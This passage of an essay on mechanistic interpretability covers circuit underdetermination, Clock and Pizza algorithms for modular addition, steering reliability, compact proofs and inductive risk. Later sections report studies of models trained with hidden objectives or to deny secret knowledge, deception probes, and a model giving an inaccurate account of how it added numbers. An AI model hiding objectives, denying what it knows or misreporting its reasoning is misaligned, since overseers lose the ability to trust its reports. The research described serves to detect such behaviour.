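A preference for small circuits gives the wrong answer in the example with parts A and B. The smallest perfect circuits are A alone and B alone. The network treats A and B identically, so a rule that also treats them identically cannot choose between them. The preference also rejects the circuit with both parts, the only one that predicts the results of the interventions. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that sparsity, the share of the network that a circuit leaves out, did not single out one explanation. They doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to dismiss a quite different explanation.

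Simplicity is more useful for ruling out very complicated mappings. If it takes an eight-layer network to find one yes-or-no variable in a layer, a sensible measure of complexity would count that network as part of the explanation. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, so it isn't clear whether to prefer a rotation that gives 90 per cent accuracy or a small non-linear mapping that gives 97. The title of Sutter and colleagues' paper refers to this dilemma.

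### Fewer mappings and more interventions

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' proof does not apply to these, and in their experiments the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's own performance fairly closely. A later layer can also recover a linearly encoded variable with a weighted sum, which gives some reason to think the network could use it. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a clearly non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who only look for linear variables would be unlikely to find one.

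Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear view, but that they can't formally justify this. They note that linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even linear mappings may have learned part of the task.

Banning complicated mappings solves the problem that every algorithm fits, but it doesn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues used only groups of neurons, with no rotations, and still found several algorithms that passed.

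More interventions can help. They eliminated two of the three perfect circuits in the A and B example, and one more swap would test the disputed step in the two XOR readings. Méloux and colleagues' measure swaps one variable at a time, so swapping several together might eliminate more of their mappings. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the remaining explanations. Two pathways may both be active on some inputs and not on others, and an experimenter who chose the wrong inputs would miss the difference.

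Philosophers of science call it contrastive underdetermination when the evidence supports several rival theories equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results in every experiment. One could call them the same theory in two notations, but only because they make all the same predictions. The two readings of neurons x and y predict different results for an experiment that anyone with the network could perform, so they are real rivals and the ambiguity between them is temporary. Temporary ambiguities should be more common in neural networks than in physics or biology, since an experimenter can set any activation to any value. But if two explanations disagree only about which activations represent a variable, another swap may not decide between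 them, because the proponents of each will interpret it using their own mapping.

### Working with several explanations

*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit the evidence, or an estimate of that set, instead of only the one their method returned. They can still make definite claims if those claims are true under every explanation that fits.

For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every algorithm that passed the test. In all twelve mappings, the middle neuron of the first hidden layer computes whether both inputs are 1, though some mappings exchange 0 and 1. The mappings differ on which of the other two neurons in that layer computes whether at least one input is 1, and on whether the network performs the redundant check. The evidence therefore supports the claim about the middle neuron better than it supports any complete algorithm. That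 support depends on the test, however. Half of the 24 circuit readings of the same network, which did not have to predict the results of any swaps, give the middle neuron a different role.

Researchers cannot find every explanation that fits the evidence about a language model, but they can repeat a search with different random seeds, data and ablation methods, and report which parts of the result recur. This gives only a lower bound on how much the possible explanations vary, because a method that always selects the same kind of circuit will miss any others that fit equally well.

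Some people think a unique explanation isn't needed. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss with some sympathy, an explanation has to help people predict or control a network, and two incompatible explanations may both do that. They interpret Wu and colleagues' side of the dispute over patching directions in GPT-2 as pragmatic. A realist holds that the network runs one particular algorithm and that the task is to discover which. *Dead Salmons* favours the pragmatic view but notes that a realist has even more reason to care about identifiability, since evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which one the network runs.

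The pragmatic view works as long as the explanations that fit the evidence lead to the same answer for the purpose at hand. For the network with parts A and B, the circuit with A alone always predicts the output correctly. But someone who used that circuit to stop the network from outputting 1 would conclude that disabling A is enough, when B would still produce that output.

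## Knowing a mechanism and predicting behaviour

Mistakes about a network's mechanism can lead to mistakes about its behaviour. This doesn't mean that anyone who can predict a network's behaviour understands the network, or that understanding part of it is enough to predict what it will do. Philosophers of science debated how closely explanation and prediction are related long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks.

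### Hempel's symmetry thesis

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. A prediction has the same form, except that the event hasn't been observed yet. This symmetry thesis implies that every good explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel later defended the first claim and left the second open.

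The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. At 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, using h = s tan θ, but the shadow's length doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Similarly, a falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it.

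Michael Scriven used a medical example to argue against the claim that an explanation must also allow prediction. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so a patient's syphilis explains the paresis. But nobody could have predicted it, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Hempel replied that this explanation is incomplete, and that a complete one would include whatever distinguishes the patients who develop paresis. That may be true, but most explanations that biologists and interpretability researchers have are incomplete in this way.

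In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver applied the objection about prediction to models of the brain. People who wag their index fingers in alternation switch abruptly to moving them in unison when they speed up, and one of the models they discussed is an equation that predicts this switch well. Kaplan and Craver argued that the equation only describes the switch, because nothing in it stands for a part of the nervous system. They require the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations between those parts. In causal abstraction, the requirement is much the same for an algorithm proposed as an explanation of a neural network.

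Other philosophers think this rules out good explanations. Lauren Ross replied in 2015 that neurons with quite different molecular parts can respond to a rising electric current in the same way, and that mathematicians can show why by reducing the equations for these neurons to a single simple model. We want to know why the molecular differences don't matter, and a description of each neuron's parts would not explain that.

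A simpler example is a neural network that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. It can't compute XOR with any weights. To output 0 on (0, 0), it needs b to be 0 or less. To output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above 0, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is above 0 too. Since b isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above 0, and the network wrongly outputs 1 on (1, 1). With this proof, we can explain why every such network fails, and predict that future ones will, without using the weights of any particular one. But the proof depends on how the network combines its inputs, so a defender of Kaplan and Craver could say it describes a very abstract mechanism.

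In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory that predicts aggregate quantities, such as how a network's performance changes with its size, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own project to physics. Some laws of this kind already predict well, but Simon and colleagues think the laws' assumptions should eventually be derived from first principles, so a curve that fits the data would still need an explanation.

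### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

Networks that do modular addition show that behaviour can be predicted well even when the mechanism is in doubt. Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12, as on a clock. The network takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c from 0 to p − 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. They concluded that it places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113. The network then uses trigonometric identities to get from the points for a and b to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and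 from there to

logit(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Each cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer's margin over the wrong ones would be small. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. If we add a cosine with k = 5, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

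With fitted values of α, this formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values slightly improved the network's performance on test pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives both numbers equal weight whatever they are. Constant attention can only average the two points on the circle, and the average is

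cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this point from the centre depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The MLP then in effect doubles the angle, which gives the logits

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the same for every c, so unless it is zero, it changes the right answer's lead but not which answer scores highest. It is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their average is then the centre of the circle. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others. A network that follows either algorithm on several circles can therefore answer every question correctly.

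Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues looked for differences in the logits and inside the networks:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry compares how much a logit changes when the activations for a are changed slightly with how much it changes when the same change is made to those for b. The two effects are equal in the Pizza, because the network uses only the average of the activations, but they differ in the Clock, because it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, where the logit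 depends on that difference. This measure needs only the logits, so it is a finer kind of behavioural evidence.

Computing the gradients requires access to the network's internals, as does the test that keeps only one circle. After Zhong and colleagues had isolated a circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, which might have been mistaken for good support if nobody had thought of the Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures this risk with artificial logits. The Clock's mathematical terms explained 81 per cent of the variance in logits made by the Pizza formula, and the reverse figure was also 81 per cent. A high explained variance is therefore weak evidence for either formula until one has tried the other.

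### Are there really two algorithms?

Later work casts doubt on whether the two algorithms are separate. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem is a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that look alike at that frequency, and the right answer is the one that fits all the frequencies.

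The number of frequencies this takes grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. McCracken and colleagues proved that m randomly chosen frequencies put the right answer ahead of every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five, though training had selected them, so they weren't random. McCracken and colleagues then counted the frequencies in networks of several designs, with moduli spanning orders of magnitude, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. An account that leaves out most of the detail thus predicted something about networks that nobody had trained yet.

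Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. If a network follows the Clock, the numbers that reach the MLP should lie on a circle, at an angle given by a + b. If it follows the Pizza, they should fill a disc, since averages of points on a circle lie inside it. In hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of attention nearly always produced the disc. The disc appeared even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

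The networks still differ in their logits and gradients, and people can disagree about whether such differences amount to different algorithms. Networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together also did not form the disc. Their activations formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and their final outputs depended little on a − b. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 for its own networks, which is strong evidence against the Pizza. But the torus networks show that a network can produce an output pattern like the Clock's without using the Clock's intermediate step.

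If the correction is right, Nanda and colleagues' formula for the logits still holds, as does their finding that the MLP's activations contain cos(w(a + b)), but their account of the network's intermediate steps was wrong, or at least described a different layer. As Joshi and colleagues put it, high predictive accuracy doesn't by itself establish a mechanism that one can manipulate. The formula predicted nearly all the variance in the logits, yet researchers were still disputing the intermediate steps two years later.

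Language models use similar methods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B adds using circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and uses the same circles to work out which month comes six months after August. It also warns that the phrase "the addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism, when several interacting mechanisms perform the addition.

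### A true account of one part

A correct account of one part of a network can give the wrong idea of what the whole network does. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the neurons in a network that does modular addition in effect vote on the answer. Each neuron's vote is biased by its own frequency and phase, and the biases cancel out when there are enough different neurons. Someone could know exactly how one neuron votes and still be unable to predict the network's answer.

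Zhong and colleagues' experiments with isolated circles show roughly how large the error is. With only its main circle, the constant-attention network was right 32.8 per cent of the time. A researcher who understood that circle perfectly and knew nothing of the others would expect the network to fail on about two-thirds of all pairs, but the full network hardly ever fails.

Interactions between parts cause the same difficulty in language models, which have far more parts. We can know that an attention head copies names without knowing whether its effect will outweigh that of the heads that suppress the name, or what other heads would do if it were removed.

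### Steering works on average

A direction that changes a model's behaviour on average may have little effect on a particular input, or the opposite of the intended effect. Researchers usually find such directions as they do for refusals, by averaging differences in activations, in this case between paired prompts. The prompts in each pair are identical except for the answer at the end, which shows the desired behaviour in only one of them. Researchers then measure how much the direction raises the logit of the desired answer relative to that of the other answer.

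In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering on a wide range of behaviours and found that its effect varied greatly, both between behaviours and between inputs for the same behaviour. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features, such as which letter stood for the desired answer in a multiple-choice question, so a steering direction that seemed to represent a behaviour partly represented a preference for one label.

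*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for steering directions made with seven types of prompt. Every type raised the average for the desired answer, but 29 to 43 per cent of samples, depending on the type, moved the opposite way. A prediction that steering would help on a given sample would therefore be right at most 57 to 71 per cent of the time. On the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half the samples moved the wrong way.

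Trying other prompts doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that different types of prompt could produce quite different directions, but that the effects of these directions on behaviour were highly correlated. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one direction tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Checking how similar the differences in activations are in direction, before averaging them, helps to predict how well steering will work. If they point roughly the same way, their average represents each of them well and steering tends to be stronger and more reliable, whereas the average of differences that point in many directions may resemble none of them. The 2025 study found that this similarity, measured only on the training pairs, predicted both the size of the effect and the share of samples that moved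 the wrong way. It predicts how well steering will work for a behaviour as a whole, which falls short of predicting what steering will do to a single input.

None of this refutes the causal claim that adding the direction changes the average. But people who have seen a few striking examples can easily mistake the average for a prediction about the next prompt.

### Circuits on new inputs

Researchers usually find a circuit using one kind of prompt, so its success there is weak evidence that it will work on other wordings of the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with many shared connections within each group and almost none between the groups.

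Circuits that share few connections might still be interchangeable, so a better test is to take a circuit found on one version of a task and run it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for 136 pairs of versions, using 600 prompts per version to find the circuit and 200 to test it. A transfer counted as a failure if the imported circuit was less faithful than the version's own circuit by more than chance variation would explain. Transfers succeeded in fewer than half of the pairs. In all three models tested, some pairs of versions of the Mary and John task seemed to require different mechanisms. No pair of arithmetic versions did, so changing the wording doesn't always change the mechanism.

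The Mary and John circuit also shows that a prediction based on a mechanism can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. If the model removed every name that occurs twice, an extra sentence repeating Mary would leave it with no name, and it should do no better than guess between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found that such sentences did cause many more errors, but the model still preferred the right name 77 per cent of the time. The three-step description of what the circuit's parts do therefore doesn't carry over to these prompts, although *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the model handles them with all the same parts, plus connections from the additional words.

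If a model uses the same circuit for many versions of a task, one might expect it to do well on new versions. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes assessing models by how consistently they use the same circuit, as well as testing them on individual inputs. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to sums written in different formats. A stable circuit would not guarantee correct answers, since a model can make the same mistake consistently.

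### Proving how often a model is right

Knowing a mechanism sometimes lets researchers prove a prediction about every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These transformers have 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. But each additional number in the input multiplies the total by 64, and ten numbers would give more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

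A proof needs fewer calculations if it handles many inputs at once, and Gross and colleagues used the mechanism to work out which inputs to group. Each network has a single attention head, which attends much more to large numbers than to small ones and copies what it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives relative to the others grows by a factor of about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 45, the 50 gets over 99 per cent of the attention. If the other three are 49, it gets only about 53 per cent, so errors are likely when the largest number is only slightly larger than the others.

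Because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, Gross and colleagues could prove that the network must get an input such as (5, 20, 50, 12) right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These simpler inputs keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 12, and fill the remaining places with these or with only one of 5 and 20. This leaves roughly 64³ combinations of a largest, a last and a third number to check, instead of all 64⁴ inputs.

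They could go further by using the fact that small numbers receive hardly any attention. All third numbers well below the largest can go into one group, and the proof assumes the worst about the group. If the network passes even then, it is right on every input in the group. If it doesn't, the proof counts all of them as errors, although the network may get most of them right. This saves more work but weakens the guarantee, as these averages over 151 networks show:

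| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Group them without using the fact that some quantities hardly vary | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The proof from simplified inputs takes about four million times fewer calculations than checking everything, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The bottom two rows take about the same number of calculations, but one uses an additional fact about the networks and guarantees twice the accuracy. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, and Gross and colleagues also found that these tended to give better guarantees for networks in which the assumption was closer to the truth. For one type of proof, the accuracy of the assumption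 explained 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* recommends this test because it favours explanations that are both accurate and simple.

A random sample of a few thousand inputs, though, would estimate the network's accuracy much more precisely than the guarantee of 70 per cent does, with a small and known risk of error. The proof has no such risk, but a guarantee of 95.3 per cent means the network might still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. People who worry about rare failures would need a guarantee extremely close to 100 per cent, and for these networks only checking every input comes near that.

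### Why the proofs have stayed small

Errors that look like noise are the main obstacle to larger proofs. Any simple description of a network leaves small errors, and a proof must allow for the worst possible combination of them unless someone can rule it out. Suppose a description leaves 100 errors, each +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 1 in size, but the worst case is 10. The gap grows faster across several steps of multiplication. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting guarantee was useless.

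They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, a better understanding of the algorithm wouldn't help, because the trouble comes from the part of the network that has no structure to understand. They suggest that researchers might replace strict proofs with estimates that assume errors behave typically, though these estimates wouldn't cover the worst case.

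Their networks also had only one layer and no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied the MLPs in networks that use the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every possible input, but this did not show how it does so. Yip and colleagues explain the doubling as numerical integration. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and the sum of these areas approximates the area under a curve, which equals the required value. With this kind of explanation, it is possible to prove a bound on the error of the whole sum without trying every input.

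Another group, led by Wilson Wu and Louis Jaburi, applied compact proofs in 2024 to networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. They used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. When they tried to build proofs from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, they got no useful guarantee. Those explanations had seemed convincing on the usual evidence, but trying to turn them into proofs exposed gaps. The time saved is modest and the task is a toy one, so the result is still far from a guarantee about a language model.

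### Predicting where a network will fail

Even without a proof, a mechanism can help with prediction if it shows where to look for failures. The Pizza formula implies that a network with a single circle should fail on pairs that are nearly opposite on that circle, because the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is close to zero for them. For the circle with k = 17, this happens when a and b differ by 26 or 33, where the factor is about 0.03. The Clock formula doesn't have this factor, so it doesn't predict these failures.

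Zhong and colleagues tested this by isolating the circles. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary-attention network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Tests on the intact network would never have revealed the weakness, because the other circles compensated for it. The result is strong evidence that the constant-attention network uses the Pizza rather than the Clock.

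However, this failure occurred in a network the researchers had deliberately damaged. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about Mary caused errors in an intact network, but they admitted that someone might have thought of it without knowing about the circuit. To show that knowing a mechanism helps predict behaviour, one has to compare the resulting predictions with what a good behavioural tester would have found without that knowledge.

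### Comparisons with behavioural methods

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers also trained the model to aim for high scores by adding such features, and it added even some that its training had never rewarded. A tester who noticed only the chocolate would have had no reason to expect the other features, but one who discovered the objective could have predicted them.

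Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. Some teams got important clues from sparse autoencoder features, but their success can't be credited to internal methods alone. Searching the training data would have helped them even if they had never looked inside the model. Only one team was limited to conversation, so the skill of its members might also have made the difference.

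Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared individual methods more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. In most settings, the best method was behavioural. The investigator writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which often reveals the information. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but usually less.

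These contests measure how well investigators discover something about a model, which is only part of predicting what it will do. Probes have also been tested for monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes flagged conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, using roughly a millionth of the computation. That is a good reason to use probes, but achieving it required no knowledge of how the monitored model works out what is at stake, or of whether it uses that information at all.

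## How much evidence is enough to accept a claim

A company can use a probe to flag risky conversations because the probe works, while doubting that anyone knows what it detects. Philosophers distinguish this kind of reliance from belief. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1992 that believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, whereas accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary. During a trial, for example, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it.

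Bas van Fraassen had distinguished acceptance from belief differently in 1980. In his view, a scientist who accepts a theory believes only that it is right about everything observable, and is committed to working with it. His distinction is awkward to apply to neural networks, because anyone with the weights can observe every activation and the result of every intervention. Someone who believed that a circuit was right about all of those would have little left to doubt. Cohen's version fits interpretability better, because it allows a researcher to use the Mary and John circuit to decide which heads to study next while believing, as Wang and colleagues' own tests suggest, that the circuit is incomplete.

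### What it costs to be wrong

In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

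A short calculation gives the threshold. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Rejecting a claim here means only declining to rely on it. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)A, and that of rejecting is pR, so accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p)A < pR, which means p > A / (A + R)

Suppose researchers claim that their probe for deception reads the same signal the model uses to decide whether to deceive someone. They put the probability of this at 90 per cent. The costs below are invented.

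| Use of the claim | A | R | Threshold | Accept at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | 1 | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Supporting the release of a model | 99 | 1 | 99% | No |

If the claim is false, the researcher loses a couple of weeks on a bad experiment, about as much as they would lose by ignoring a good lead. The developer, however, might release a model that deceives people without setting off the alarm, which is far worse than a delay. The same person could therefore accept the claim when planning an experiment but refuse to rely on it when deciding whether to release the model, without being inconsistent, since their belief is the same in both cases.

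Expressed in odds, the threshold is A/R, so someone who starts at even odds needs a likelihood ratio above 99 to support the release. The ratio of 3.2 from the earlier example of a probe with a control is enough for choosing an experiment. Supporting the release would take four independent results of that strength, because 3.2⁴ is about 105, but experiments that use the same method on the same network are seldom independent.

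The developer can also postpone the decision and run another test. If the claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, declining to rely on it has an expected loss of 0.9, so a test that settled the matter would be worth up to 0.9 to the developer. The same test is worth at most 0.1 to the researcher, who would otherwise accept the claim at an expected loss of 0.1. It may therefore make sense for a developer to pay for a test that researchers reasonably skip.

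A and R also depend on whose losses one counts. A developer bears most of the loss from a delay but only part of the harm a bad release would do to others. If it counts only 9 of the 99 units of harm, its threshold falls to 90 per cent. So a developer and a regulator can agree completely about the evidence but disagree about whether to accept the claim.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept any claims, since they could report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences of error. But nobody can calculate the probability that a circuit is right, and researchers make many judgements before they have a result to report. Heather Douglas, who revived the subject in 2000, pointed out that these earlier judgements carry inductive risk too. In interpretability, they include which ablation to use, which prompts to leave out, and how active a feature must be to count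 as active. Douglas also argued that researchers may use values to help decide how much evidence they need, but not as a substitute for evidence. For example, a deadline may be a reason to act on weak evidence without being a reason to think a model is safe.

### Taking findings on trust

Most people who rely on a finding about a neural network have not run the experiment, and many couldn't. They take the word of those who did, which philosophers call testimony. Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that this can be reasonable even when the expert can't give a full explanation. We trust experienced doctors and engineers because their judgements have proved reliable, even though they often reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. Oh extends this argument to methods that explain scientific prediction models after training, but excludes generative models such as chatbots.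 The argument depends on a track record, and interpretability has little of one because researchers rarely know the right answer to check a proposed circuit against.

Where there is no track record, a reader can at least check whether outsiders could have found a mistake. GPT-2's weights are public, so Miller and colleagues could question the faithfulness score of the Mary and John circuit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could likewise dispute an example of the Clock because Zhong and colleagues had published the network. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. A finding that has survived such checks deserves more trust than one that only the original team could check.

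Rerunning the original code catches errors in it but repeats every choice the first team made. *Dead Salmons* cites a neuroscience study in which different research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. The evidence is therefore stronger when a second team makes its own choices, and stronger still when it uses a different method.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team reports a mechanism 80 per cent of the time if it exists and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. One report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and two independent reports have a ratio of 16. But suppose three-quarters of the false reports come from a flaw in the method that would mislead any team using it. If the mechanism doesn't exist, two teams using that method will both report it about 15.3 per cent of the time. The ratio for two reports is then 0.64/0.153, or about 4.2,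 so the second report adds almost no evidence.

After many findings in psychology failed to replicate, the field adopted reforms. *Dead Salmons* lists these reforms, which include larger samples and preregistration, where researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration would suit a confirmatory test of a circuit better than the search for one, since researchers seldom know in advance which attention heads they will find.

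### An audit of stated assumptions

Readers can judge a finding more easily if its authors say what it depends on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) reports an audit of how often authors do this. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to single out the claimed cause. For example, anyone who infers a mechanism from patching assumes that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway.

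None of the 30 papers in Lin and Liu's audit had a section stating the assumptions behind causal claims. Lin and Liu also counted the papers that used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating those assumptions. They found 19 under a strict rule for settling disagreements between coders and 26 under a permissive one.

The two people who coded the 30 papers saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract can't show whether a paper has a particular section, so the coding established only that no abstract pointed to one. Lin and Liu got better evidence from a separate audit of ten papers, in which one coder searched the main texts. None of the ten had a dedicated section, though six discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and don't offer the counts as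 estimates for the whole field.

The coders often disagreed. When rating how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed in 57 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. For the misuse of validation scores, it was 0.43. Lin and Liu think the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, since clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to spot. But a vague coding rule, or asking people to judge a paper by its abstract, could also have caused it.

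A paper can test an assumption without giving it its own heading. In their audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu recorded no test that could have falsified Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John circuit. But Wang and colleagues' completeness test could have falsified it, and the circuit failed that test for some sets of attention heads.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, how they identified the cause. They also want authors to number their assumptions in the main text and, for each one, give the evidence, say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the Mary and John circuit, the assumptions would be that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel pathways, and that the margin between the two names captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu accept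 that such sections could become boilerplate. But if papers had stated the assumption about parallel pathways, readers would have known at once which earlier claims Makelov and colleagues' results on dormant pathways put in doubt.

### The model as a witness

A chatbot can also answer questions about itself, which raises the question of how much its answers count as evidence. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

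In an attribution graph of the calculation, one path estimated the size of the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, and the graph showed no carrying.

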